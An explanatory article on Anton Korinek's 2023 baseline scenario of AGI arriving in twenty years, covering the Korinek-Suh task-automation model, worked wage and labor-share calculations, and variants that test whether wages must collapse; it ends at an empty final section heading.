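# Anton Korinek's baseline AGI scenario: twenty years to AGI, wages and labor's share of income

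## What the scenario says and what it was written for

In Anton Korinek's baseline scenario, AI improves gradually over twenty years until it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to perform every work task that a human can. Output grows much faster than in past decades because a shortage of workers no longer holds it back. Wages rise at first and then collapse as AGI approaches.

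Korinek is a professor of economics at the University of Virginia. He studied financial crises early in his career and turned to the economics of AI in 2015. Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* that he now heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and co-directs a university initiative on the same subject. Anthropic describes him as on leave from his professorship. When he published the scenario, he listed no post at an AI company. His main outside role then was leading the economics work at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

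The scenario is the second of three that Korinek wrote for economic policymakers in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023), published in December 2023 in *Finance & Development*, the magazine of the International Monetary Fund. Korinek calls it the "baseline" scenario, which doesn't mean he thinks it the most likely. The curves behind all three scenarios come from a model he built with the economist Donghyun Suh. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) set out the full model a few months later.

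### Is there a hardest task?

Korinek and Suh rank all the tasks in the economy by how hard they are for a machine, and prefer to measure this by the amount of computation a task needs. The resulting order is quite unlike the human one. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet takes almost no computation, while walking on two legs over uneven ground, which people do without thinking, takes a great deal. Automation starts with the easiest tasks and moves on to harder ones. The three scenarios differ, first of all, in whether there is a limit to how hard tasks can get.

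The tasks in this line are much smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, putting a sentence together and reading the expression on a student's face. Defining tasks this narrowly lets Korinek and Suh answer the objection that new technology has always created new work. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. The job is new, but people were already defining goals, writing drafts, reading results and deciding whether to try again. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that new jobs only recombine old tasks. If they do, a machine that can do every small task can do the new jobs too. Korinek and Suh accept that innovation typically creates new whole job tasks, which are what labor economists usually measure.

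One answer is that the line of tasks has no end, so people can always do something harder than what machines have mastered. Korinek connects this view with experience since the Industrial Revolution, as machines took over simple manual and mental work and people moved on to more complex work. Humans have "retreated into the unautomated tail" of the distribution, as Korinek (2023) put it in *AI and the Economy*, a set of slides from that September. If this pattern continues, the result is Scenario I, business as usual, in which AI displaces some workers but also creates jobs that are on average more productive than the ones they lost. Korinek and Suh show that even if the line is endless, wages keep rising only if a large enough share of all work consists of very hard tasks.

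The other answer is that there is a limit to how complex a task the human brain can do, and that machines will eventually reach it as they keep improving. The brain takes in sights, sounds and touch, and puts out movements, thoughts and emotional responses. Korinek counts creativity and intuition among these outputs, as results of computation that nobody fully understands yet. He adds that by many measures the leading AI models of 2023 already came close to the brain in computational complexity, and that AI systems can exchange information far faster than people can through speech and the senses.

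The model assumes that machines can do a task once they have enough computing power for it. A single threshold rises over time, and machines can do everything below it. This assumption is more doubtful than the premise that a brain is finite, which few people would dispute. In a later paper, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) gives reasons to believe something like it. One is that scaling laws, the regular relationship between the computation that goes into an AI model and how well the model performs, had by then held for more than a decade. Another is a mathematical result that neural networks can approximate any function, given sufficient resources and training data. How much is sufficient for the hardest human tasks remains an open question, and the scenario depends on the answer.

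Scenario II combines a limit on task complexity with a separate assumption that AI will need twenty years to reach the most complex tasks. Scenario III, the aggressive one, changes only that number, to five. Someone can therefore accept the limit without accepting the twenty-year timeline.

| Scenario | Hardest human task | AGI arrives | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Business as usual | none | never | keep rising |
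| II. Baseline | exists | after 20 years | rise, then collapse |
| III. Aggressive | exists | after 5 years | rise, then collapse much sooner |

### Where the twenty years come from

The twenty-year figure is the upper end of a guess by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he wrote on Twitter, "I now predict five to 20 years but without much confidence". His previous forecast had been 30 to 50 years, according to The Next Web's *When will AGI arrive?* (2023). Korinek and Suh say they based one scenario on each end of the new range. Neither number is an estimate from data on how fast machines have been taking over tasks.

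The guess also changed meaning when Korinek used it in the model. Hinton was writing about digital intelligence overtaking people. In the IMF article this became a forecast of AI that can perform any intellectual task, and in Scenario II AI performs all human work, including repairing roofs and lifting patients. Korinek later closed the gap in *Economic Policy Challenges* by explicitly assuming that robots will be able to do any physical work soon after AGI arrives. He acknowledges in a footnote that such robots will probably take longer than five years. This is a bigger problem for the aggressive scenario than for the baseline, which allows more time, though a reader who expects robotics to lag far behind software would need to push the baseline's date back too. The 2024 paper also restores Hinton's "without much confidence", which Korinek had left out of the magazine article, though he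 did call the range a conjecture there.

Hinton's estimate has changed since then. In April 2025 he told CBS, speaking of superintelligence, that there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less", as PPC Land reported. In Fortune (2026), he again spoke of the next twenty years, but this time for AI to close the gap with Albert Einstein, a much higher bar than matching the average worker.

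Korinek's own timelines have also mostly become shorter. In *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), the slides for an October lecture in Vienna, Korinek kept the baseline at "within 20 years" but changed the fast case from five years to between three and five. The following April, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) gave 10 to 20 years for the baseline and two to five for the fast case. In a speech that June, Korinek (2025) cut these to about ten years and one to five. Twenty years from the original article ends in late 2043, while ten years from the June speech ends in mid-2035, so anyone who cites "Korinek's baseline" ought to say which version they mean.

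In 2023 Korinek called himself highly uncertain and gave each of the three scenarios, including the baseline, a probability above 10 percent, with no more exact figure. The Vienna slides kept the same threshold. The baseline's probability could therefore be anything from just over 10 percent to just under 80 percent. The two AGI scenarios together get more than 20 percent, which is more than enough to justify planning for them, and Korinek wanted the number only for planning.

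### Wages, shares and the three findings

The scenario includes claims about wages and, through the model, about how income is divided between workers and owners. The labor share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers. In the United States, it is about 60 cents of each dollar, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, and the other 40 cents go to capital. Capital means everything people have produced that helps to produce more, including machines, robots and computing power. The return to capital is what one unit of capital earns in a year, before subtracting depreciation, the value it loses through wear and age.

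A hypothetical economy produces 100 a year with capital worth 400. Workers receive 60 and owners 40, so the labor share is 60 percent and the return to capital is 10 percent. Some years later, the same number of workers produce 150 with capital worth 500, and workers and owners receive 75 each. Wages have risen by a quarter, while the labor share has fallen to 50 percent and the return to capital has risen to 15 percent.

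Workers' total earnings equal their share of income multiplied by output, so a falling share reduces those earnings only if output grows too little to make up for it. If the share falls by a quarter, output must grow by a third to keep earnings level. In the most extreme case of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the US labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, while output ends up 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Total labor income is therefore about the same as it would have been without AI. The economist Tabarrok (2026) cites this result in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* to support his argument that a falling labor share need not mean falling labor income. The 2023 baseline is harsher for workers because wages eventually collapse.

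In Korinek's model, output continues on its familiar path under business as usual and grows much faster in both AGI scenarios, where scarce labor no longer limits it. Wages rise at first in all three scenarios, but only while labor is scarce, and they plummet as the economy gets close to AGI. The boom in output and the collapse in wages both happen because comparatively abundant machines replace scarce workers.

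The economic history in *Economic Policy Challenges* helps explain the third finding. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce, and population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to survive on. Then technology and machinery began to improve quickly, and labor became the bottleneck because workers could not be reproduced the way machines could. Output in advanced countries has since grown about 20-fold, and average returns to labor have risen roughly in step. If machines can do everything that workers do, factories can in effect produce labor, and it loses the scarcity that made it expensive. In this account, high wages are a feature of one period of economic history and depend on production still needing human workers.

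Korinek argues that because the process that cuts wages also produces the extra income, it should be possible to design institutions that compensate workers and still leave everyone better off. It follows from the model that a society could afford this, but whether the owners of the machines would agree to pay is a political question outside the model. The problem is worse across borders, where no common tax system exists, and in his Vienna slides Korinek calls the global distribution of income the most severe part of the challenge.

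Korinek writes that the curves illustrate possibilities and are not precise predictions. The model describes an efficient economy in which workers earn a competitive wage. Real firms reorganize slowly, regulators intervene, and chip shortages can limit how fast computing capacity grows, so AGI could spread through the economy well after it becomes technically possible. Most of these frictions would only delay the outcome, but a society's decision to reserve some jobs for humans could change it permanently.

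### What Korinek asked of policymakers

Korinek borrows an idea from finance. Investors who can't tell which asset will do well hold several, and he argues that governments facing sharply divided experts should likewise avoid planning for a single future. He wants them to stress-test their institutions against each of the three scenarios. The term comes from bank supervision, where it means working out whether a bank would survive a severe but possible downturn. The twenty years are a guess, which hardly matters for a stress test but does matter if someone uses the date to decide how long a reform can wait. A finance ministry, for example, can work out what a collapse in wages would do to its income tax revenue without knowing when the collapse will begin.

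Where an institution fails the test, he recommends reform, and he expects much of it to be gradual, through changes to the tax system and a wider social safety net. He also suggests introducing a small basic income that the government can scale up when necessary. A small payment costs little if business as usual continues, and if wages do fall, the system for paying people is already running. In the Vienna slides he called this a "Seed UBI" (universal basic income). He also recommends that governments appoint teams of experts to regularly review the scenarios and revise their probabilities, using indicators ranging from technical benchmarks to labor market statistics.

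Korinek has since widened his thinking on the remedy. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England in June, Korinek (2026) presented universal basic capital alongside universal basic income, and called for social insurance that does not depend on having a job. A basic income needs a government that keeps collecting and paying out money each year, whereas basic capital would give people a stake in the machines, so that they receive part of the return directly when wages no longer support them.

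## Calculating the twenty-year path of wages and the labor share

A few equations produce the rise and collapse of wages in the baseline scenario, and a reader can recalculate the wage path in a spreadsheet. The same equations produce a path for the labor share that looks quite different from that of wages.

### From single tasks to total output

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task below a threshold called the automation index, I, which rises over time. The automated fraction, Φ, is the share of all tasks below I. In an automated task, a unit of capital does exactly as much as a unit of labor, so firms use whichever is cheaper.

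Different tasks are much harder to substitute for one another. A hospital can't make up for a shortage of nurses by running more blood tests. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can shift between tasks, and Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5. If one task becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to another, firms reduce their relative use of it by only about 5 percent, so they spend a larger share of their money on it. Work that machines can't yet do can therefore become very well paid.

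While labor is scarce, firms put all their workers on the unautomated tasks and spread their capital evenly over the automated ones. This is region 1. With K for capital, L for labor and A for the general level of productivity, output is

Y = A · [Φ^(1/σ) · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

and the wage, which equals what one more worker would add to output, is

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) · (Y/L)^(1/σ) · (1−Φ)^(1/σ)

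Both become much simpler when σ is 0.5 and L is 1:

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²]

w = Y² · (1−Φ)² / A

Each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital, and each unautomated task gets L/(1−Φ) units of labor. As automation advances, the same capital is spread over more tasks and the same workers over fewer. Labor stays scarce as long as an automated task has more capital than an unautomated task has labor. The economy enters region 2 when the two amounts are equal, which happens when K/L equals Φ/(1−Φ).

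In region 2, too few human-only tasks remain to keep all the workers busy, so some of them do automated tasks alongside the machines. An extra worker then adds as much output as an extra unit of capital. Output becomes A · (K + L), and both the wage and the return to capital equal A. This can happen well before machines can do everything. The switching point doesn't depend on σ, so once the economy has crossed it, wages can't stay above A even if tasks are very hard to substitute for one another.

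### Why wages rise and then fall

Automating one more task affects the wage in two ways. The productivity effect raises it, because plentiful capital takes over a task from scarce labor and total output grows. The displacement effect lowers it, because the workers who used to do that task must move to the remaining tasks, where each additional worker adds less output.

When machines do few tasks and capital is plentiful, the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect. The productivity effect shrinks as capital spreads over more tasks, and it reaches zero at the edge of region 2. The displacement effect keeps growing because displaced workers have fewer tasks to move to. For a fixed amount of capital, the wage therefore rises and then falls as automation advances.

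The fall can be abrupt. Korinek and Suh give an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labor and σ at 0.2, which makes tasks depend on each other even more strongly. Wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 percent of tasks. Once machines do about 83 percent of tasks, wages begin a drop of roughly 85 percent. The economy enters region 2 when machines do 91 percent of tasks.

In practice capital also grows, because automation raises the return on it and people invest more. More capital makes labor scarce relative to capital again and pushes wages up. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

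### The published values and results

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.5 |
| Productivity (A) | 0.5 |
| Labor (L) | 1 |
| Discount rate | 0.04 |
| Risk aversion | 2 |
| Depreciation rate | 0.1 |
| Starting automated fraction (Φ) | 0.608 |
| Starting capital (K) | 4.6 |

The discount rate measures how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later. Risk aversion here measures how much they dislike consuming little in one year and a lot in another. Korinek and Suh describe these values, along with σ, A and depreciation, as standard in the literature. The evidence for σ is thin. Korinek and colleagues kept σ at 0.5 in their 2026 model. They trace that value to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations and acknowledge that other estimates range from below one to above one. The tasks in the 2024 model are far smaller than occupations.

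Korinek and Suh chose the starting automated fraction and the starting capital to produce a labor share of 66 percent with capital at its steady state, the level at which people would neither add to it nor run it down. They did not set the fraction by counting the tasks that machines could do in 2024. The published values give 66 percent, but they imply a return to capital of about 16 percent, slightly above the 14 percent that a steady state requires. Capital would therefore grow a little at first, and raise wages, even if automation stopped.

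From this start, the automated fraction rises in a straight line to 1 over the twenty years Korinek took from Hinton's guess, or by about two percentage points a year. The rise is linear because Korinek and Suh assume that the automation index grows exponentially, as computing power has, and that each doubling of the index lets machines do the same number of new tasks. They support the exponential growth with data on chips and on the computation used in AI training, but offer no comparable evidence for the number of tasks at each level of difficulty.

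They then let a household choose how much to save each year to get the most out of its lifetime consumption. In this simulation, wages grow slightly in the early years and collapse before full automation. Once the economy settles in region 2, output grows by 18 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent under business as usual. In the five-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years.

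The 18 percent growth rate follows from the published values. In region 2, a unit of capital earns 0.5 a year. Subtracting 0.1 for depreciation and 0.04 for the discount rate leaves 0.36, and dividing by the risk aversion of 2 gives 0.18. To sustain this growth, the household has to invest 56 percent of output in the long run, which is unusually high. The growth figure depends on the high return making people willing to save that much.

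### A year-by-year calculation

The yearly figures below are new calculations based on the equations and starting values in Korinek and Suh's paper. They replace the household's optimal saving with a constant 30 percent of output, which makes every step easy to check.

In year 0, Φ²/K is 0.080 and (1−Φ)² is 0.154, which add up to 0.234. Dividing 0.5 by this sum gives an output of 2.14. The wage formula gives 1.40, or 66 percent of output. Investment is 30 percent of output, or 0.64, and depreciation is 0.46, so capital grows from 4.60 to 4.78. The calculation for year 1 uses this new capital and an automated fraction Φ of 0.628.

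| Year | Automated fraction | Capital | Output | Wage | Return to capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 66% |
| 1 | 63% | 4.8 | 2.26 | 1.42 | 0.18 | 63% |
| 4 | 69% | 5.4 | 2.70 | 1.44 | 0.23 | 53% |
| 5 | 71% | 5.7 | 2.88 | 1.43 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 7 | 75% | 6.3 | 3.27 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 43% |
| 10 | 80% | 7.5 | 4.00 | 1.23 | 0.37 | 31% |
| 13 | 86% | 9.0 | 4.90 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 18% |
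| 15 | 90% | 10.1 | 5.57 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 11% |
| 16 | 92% | 10.8 | 5.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 20 | 100% | 13.8 | 7.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7% |

The wage peaks in year 4, less than 3 percent above its starting level, and by year 7 it is below where it began. Most of the fall comes between year 10 and year 16, when the economy enters region 2. At that point, machines still can't do 8 percent of tasks. The wage then stays at 0.50, about 64 percent below its starting level, because A doesn't grow in this version of the model.

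Wages rise early on only because capital grows. With capital fixed at 4.6, the wage would peak when machines do about 58 percent of tasks. The simulation starts at 61 percent, so further automation alone would lower the wage from the start. At first, the productivity effect adds about 8.7 percent a year to the wage, the displacement effect subtracts 10 percent, and new capital adds 2.7 percent, leaving a small increase.

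Wages rise at the start only if the economy invests more than about 26 percent of output, 22 points of which replace worn-out capital. If it invests 25 percent, wages fall immediately. On the path in the table, the investment needed to keep wages from falling reaches 30 percent of output in year 4, so wages peak then. The required investment reaches 38 percent by year 10.

If 40 percent of output is saved, wages rise to about 1.89 in year 10, 35 percent above their starting level, and the economy doesn't enter region 2 until year 18. Wages then still fall to 0.50. An economy with ten years of strong wage growth could therefore be on this path.

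A constant saving rate is a simplification, and it matters most in the later years. At 30 percent, growth in region 2 slows toward 5 percent a year instead of settling at 18. It is also unclear who would do the saving. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) studies an economy in which workers and owners save different fractions of their incomes. In that economy, automation can reduce the saving that finances it by lowering the wages out of which workers save, until the income from machines is large enough to pay for further automation. In the example, workers receive two thirds of all income at the start and only 11 percent in year 15, so by then nearly all the saving has to come from owners. Total saving could rise above 30 percent if owners save more of their income than workers do.

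### Wages rise first, but the labor share does not

In the example, the labor share falls every year, including the four in which wages rise. It also falls every year with a 40 percent saving rate, from 66 percent at the start to 38 percent in year 10, when wages peak.

Capital would have to grow by more than 16 percent a year to stop the labor share from falling at the start. In the example, it grows by about 4 percent in the first year. Reaching 16 percent would require investing 57 percent of output. The required growth rate rises as the human-only tasks run out, to about 25 percent by year 10.

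The result doesn't depend on assuming a constant saving rate. With σ at 0.5, the labor share in region 1 equals 1 − Φ · √(R/A), where R is the return to capital. Since the automated fraction Φ rises every year, the labor share can rise only if the return to capital falls fast enough to offset this. Korinek and Suh prove that a household that saves optimally never accumulates so much capital that the return drops below the discount rate plus depreciation, here 14 percent. Even if the return fell to 14 percent immediately and stayed there, the labor share would be below its starting level after little more than two years.

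Korinek's 2023 article and the 2024 paper both describe an initial rise in wages only, so they don't imply that workers first receive a larger share of the economy's income. The distinction matters for anyone watching for the scenario's arrival. In the 30 percent example, the wage after ten years is only 12 percent below its starting level, while the labor share has more than halved.

Other models also show wages rising as the labor share falls. In the extreme case of the 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7 percent higher than it would be without AI, even though the labor share is much lower. More generally, Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in competitive economies where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the actual share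 is above that level, automation that reduces it will raise wages. They estimate that the decline in the US labor share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

Autor and Kausik also estimate that the labor share is still above the wage-maximizing level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so more automation should raise wages. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply the opposite. With capital at 4.6, the wage-maximizing labor share in their model is 71 percent, and the economy starts below that level, at 66 percent. Autor and Kausik's estimate doesn't settle the disagreement, because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which changes with the units used to measure capital. But their estimate is a reason not to treat the baseline's early wage path as well established.

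### What it would cost to compensate workers

In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household supplies all the labor and owns all the capital. When wages collapse, it loses as a worker but gains more as an owner, so nobody needs compensation. Compensation becomes an issue only when some people live from wages and others from capital, as they largely do in reality.

In year 16 of the 30 percent example, output is about 5.9, compared with 2.1 at the start, while the wage has fallen from 1.40 to 0.50. Restoring the starting wage would take 0.90, or about 15 percent of output. If the owners of capital paid for it, they would give up about a sixth of their income and still receive 4.5, compared with 0.7 at the start. By year 20 the cost would fall to 12 percent of output, because output keeps growing while the wage shortfall stays the same.

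But restoring the starting wage would only give workers what they earned sixteen years earlier, in an economy almost three times as large. Matching the wages they would have earned with 2 percent annual growth, roughly the business-as-usual rate, would take about 24 percent of output. Giving workers their original 66 percent of income would take 57 percent. These figures assume that owners keep investing as before after paying for the transfer, but a tax on capital income could well reduce investment.

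Korinek and colleagues made a similar calculation for their extreme case in 2030. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep the incomes of cognitive workers, such as managers, professionals and office staff, at the level they would have reached without AI. That transfer would be roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. They point out that transfers on this scale have no precedent as a response to new technology.

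The cost of compensating cognitive workers depends heavily on how much extra output automation brings. Korinek and colleagues also worked out a less favorable case, in which AI raises the productivity of tasks only as much as in their middle scenario, but displaces more workers and creates no new tasks for them, and the supply of capital responds weakly. GDP is then 7.2 percent higher than without AI, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of that gain.

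## Testing whether wages have to collapse

Wages collapse in the baseline because of a handful of assumptions, and changing one of them is often enough to make wages recover or keep growing. But labor's share of income ends up below its starting level in every variation that follows.

### If there is no hardest task

In the baseline, machines take over the same number of tasks every year until humans have none left. Korinek and Suh also study an economy in which tasks never run out and machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

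The number of workers on each remaining task then grows at the rate of automation, so labor stays scarce only if the capital on each automated task grows faster than that. With the published values, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. Wages collapse, as in the baseline, if machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Below that rate, wages grow forever, and they grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent a year.

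The growth rates below come from Proposition 7 in the paper. The labor shares are new calculations for a household that saves optimally.

| Remaining human tasks automated per year | Long-run wage growth | Long-run output growth | Labor share tends toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (business as usual) | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| 12% | 12% | 18% | 0 |
| 15% | 6% | 18% | 0 |
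| 20% | 0 | 18% | 0 |

Even under business as usual, workers' share of income falls well below its original 66 percent. Korinek and Suh's own formula gives a share of 57 percent instead of 40, because it assumes people save as much as they would in a fully automated economy.

Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labor share tends toward zero. The "one" in Proposition 7 must be a mistake, because workers whose wages grow by 12 percent a year can't end up with all the income of an economy that grows by 18 percent. The proof in the appendix also gives zero for this range.

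The baseline automates a twentieth of the initial human tasks each year, so the automation rate starts at 5 percent of the remaining tasks and rises as fewer remain. It passes 9 percent around year 9 and 18 percent soon after year 14. These thresholds also depend on very high saving. If people save 30 percent of output, as in the year-by-year example, capital can grow by only 5 percent a year in the long run. Wages then collapse if the automation rate is above 5 percent, and they grow fastest when it is 2.5 percent.

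A collapse can also be temporary. In what Korinek and Suh call a "bout of automation", AI quickly takes over a large fraction of tasks but leaves an endless tail of harder ones, perhaps because laws or customs protect them. Wages collapse early, much as in the five-year scenario. Capital then accumulates until labor is scarce again around year 9, and wages start to grow. A government watching only wages during the slump couldn't tell whether it was in this scenario or on the way to full automation.

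An unlimited supply of harder tasks doesn't protect every worker, either. Korinek and Suh consider workers who differ in the hardest task they can do. As machines pass each worker's limit, that worker's wage drops to a floor, A, which is what a machine earns. If a few people can always do harder tasks, a shrinking group earns ever-higher wages while nearly everyone else earns A.

Labor economists often object that innovation keeps creating new tasks for people. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs only recombine elementary tasks, but they assume this without testing it.

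Even if the reply is correct, new jobs could delay the collapse in wages. The model fixes how much each elementary task counts in production. If new jobs use only old tasks but rely more on those that are hardest to automate, the automated fraction will rise more slowly than in the baseline and wages will hold up longer.

### Scarce resources and automated research

Capital in the baseline can grow without limit. Korinek and Suh also try a version in which production needs an input in fixed supply, such as land, minerals or sunlight. Chips don't count, even if they are scarce for some years, because factories can produce more of them.

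In this scenario, the fixed resource earns a tenth of total income. Everything else matches the business-as-usual scenario, in which there are always more tasks to automate. Wages now peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarce after 25. As capital grows and the resource doesn't, the return on capital falls, and people stop adding capital once the return reaches 14 percent. Automation continues, so it eventually outpaces capital growth, however slow it is. The wage ends up equal to the return on capital, at 0.14, compared with 0.50 after the collapse in the baseline. The labor share settles above zero here because capital stops growing.

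This result depends heavily on holding general productivity, A, constant. With the resource earning a tenth of income, each 1 percent of growth in A supports 10 percent growth in capital. Productivity growth above 0.1 percent a year would therefore keep labor scarce in the long run under business as usual.

Automated research could raise A much faster than that. Korinek and Suh treat research as another set of tasks that machines gradually take over. More capital then produces more ideas, which raise output and pay for more capital. Once machines do enough of the tasks, growth accelerates without limit. If earlier discoveries make new ones neither easier nor harder, and machines do 90 percent of production tasks, they need to do only slightly more than 10 percent of research tasks to reach that point. In the simulation, output heads toward infinity shortly after year 10.

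The wage never falls below A, so rapid growth in A can lift wages again even after they have collapsed, though the labor share keeps falling. Infinite output is impossible, and Korinek and Suh expect scarce resources to limit both production and research eventually. They didn't build a model that combines the two forces, so they can't say which would dominate, or when.

### Reserving jobs and slowing automation

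Society might keep some jobs for humans after machines can do them. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. Enough of these jobs would keep labor scarce.

In the year-by-year example with 30 percent saving, reserving a tenth of all tasks for people stops automation around year 15, when the wage has fallen to about 0.6. Capital keeps growing, so labor becomes scarce again, and the wage is back above its starting level of 1.40 by year 24. After many decades the wage levels off at about 10.6, and the labor share recovers to 46 percent.

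This recovery depends on the assumption that the rest of the economy can't do without the reserved work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a shortage of judges holds back output as much as a shortage of electricity would. If people can easily get by with fewer court rulings and sermons, the gain in wages will be much smaller. The work may not stay reserved for humans, either. Korinek and Suh point out that it may become hard to defend using human judges if machines are demonstrably fairer, and that people may one day be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

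A government could also slow automation across the whole economy. Korinek and Suh calculate how quickly a planner would automate tasks to make wages grow as fast as possible. The planner would have machines take over 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, but the technology isn't advanced enough to allow this for the first 14 years. After that, the planner holds automation back, and wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing.

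Slowing automation reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost everything that full automation would have added. Taxing the owners of capital and paying the money to workers looks far cheaper, since restoring the starting wage in year 16 of the earlier example takes about 15 percent of output. Slowing automation makes more sense if voters doubt that they will receive such transfers, but it doesn't protect the labor share, which tends toward zero at the 9 percent rate.

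### If capital is cheap enough

A well-known result seems to contradict the baseline. *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) proves that better technology can't reduce the average wage if markets are competitive, doubling all inputs doubles output, and the return to capital stays fixed. The simplest proof assumes one kind of good and one kind of worker. All output goes to either workers or the owners of capital. When technology improves, existing capital earns the same as before and new capital earns only what it adds to output, so the rest of the gain has to go to workers.

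In an economy with many kinds of goods, the average wage still rises as long as investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. But some groups of workers can lose, and the labor share can fall because the amount of capital may grow faster than wages.

The proof doesn't cover the baseline, where the return to capital rises from about 16 to 50 percent. When the return rises, owners earn more on all the capital they already have, and this extra income can exceed the whole gain from better technology. Caselli and Manning mention this possibility but see no clear reason for it to happen, since interest rates depend on people's impatience and on economic growth, and the economies Caselli and Manning compare don't grow. But the baseline economy ends up growing by 18 percent a year, and such rapid growth goes with a high return.

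If the return stayed at 16 percent, Korinek and Suh's equations would give a wage of about 3.9 in year 10, compared with 1.23 in the earlier example. The economy would need about 20 units of capital by then instead of 7.5. The labor share would still fall, to 55 percent.

Cheap capital can protect wages only until machines can do the last task. After that, adding machines no longer lowers the return on capital, and Korinek and Suh prove that the wage drops to A however much people save. Caselli and Manning also make an exception for robots identical to people. In their framework, such robots would bring wages and all prices down to zero, creating an economy of "total abundance", though they say a different model would be needed to describe how the economy gets there.

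Whether more capital helps workers depends on the model. In Korinek and Suh's model, it always does while labor is scarce, because saving doesn't affect the pace of automation. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, lets firms choose how much to automate. More saving then leads to more automation, which first lowers wages and later slows their growth. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) treat robots as a separate kind of capital and assume only capitalists and skilled workers save. In their main model, wages fall first and rise later, the reverse of the baseline, and the recovery can take generations.

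Wages also depend on the kind of capital. In another of Korinek and Suh's extensions, newly automated tasks need computing power that nobody has built yet. People keep doing these tasks while it is being built, and wages fall gradually. Once the computing power has replaced all the workers in these tasks, further investment raises wages again.

### How far wages fall

The baseline's 64 percent fall depends on Korinek and Suh's assumption that one worker does exactly as much of an automated task as one unit of capital. Nothing in the starting data supports that assumption.

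Suppose replacing one worker takes four units of capital in the 39 percent of tasks that machines can't do at the start. The starting wage and labor share stay the same, because no machine does these tasks yet. But after full automation, the return to capital is 26 percent instead of 50, and the wage is 1.03, only 26 percent below its starting level. If replacing a worker takes ten units, the final wage is about 1.46, slightly above where it began. Capital keeps growing in both cases, so the labor share still tends toward zero.

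The floor also rises with general productivity, A. If A grew by 2 percent a year, the wage in year 20 would be 47 percent below its starting level instead of 64 percent.

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, builds a more general model around the cost of replacing a worker. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that computers can eventually do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. A worker is then worth the computing power needed to do the most demanding work they can do. Wages stay above zero even if machines can do everything, because hiring a person frees computing power for other uses.

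Restrepo also finds that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. His starting point is an economy with no computing power, in which human skill is the only scarce input, so this result doesn't directly contradict the baseline. He argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. They could do so only if they didn't need anything that is also in demand in the AGI economy.

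Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production needs other scarce inputs, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of many of them. Workers in the baseline do need one such input, capital. At the start, each worker has 4.6 units of capital and produces 2.14. Renting that capital at a 50 percent return would cost 2.30, more than the worker could produce with it. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers after the collapse earn A, the same wage as in an economy without any automation, but this is still 64 percent less than they earned at the start.

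How wages reach their final level depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, firms automate a worker's last tasks only when the wage has risen to the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker. Total wages then rise throughout the transition. If the limit is what AI systems can do, wages can drop suddenly when a breakthrough means the worker's skill is no longer scarce. The baseline resembles the second case because its firms start using machines as soon as the technology allows.

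Restrepo is less optimistic than Korinek and Suh about jobs reserved for humans. He separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy production is a bottleneck in his examples, while judicial work and hospitality are probably supplementary. People may keep supplementary jobs indefinitely, but their wages can't keep rising with output.

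Restrepo agrees with the baseline that the labor share tends toward zero as computing power grows, but his figures suggest that this could take a long time. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and the world's current computing capacity at 10^21, so a billion workers would equal between ten thousand and a million times today's capacity. He cites an estimate of 10^54 for the distant future, which would make the human contribution negligible. When he adds automated research to his model, wages grow along with scientific knowledge, but the labor share still goes to zero.

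## Comparing the scenario with events since 2023

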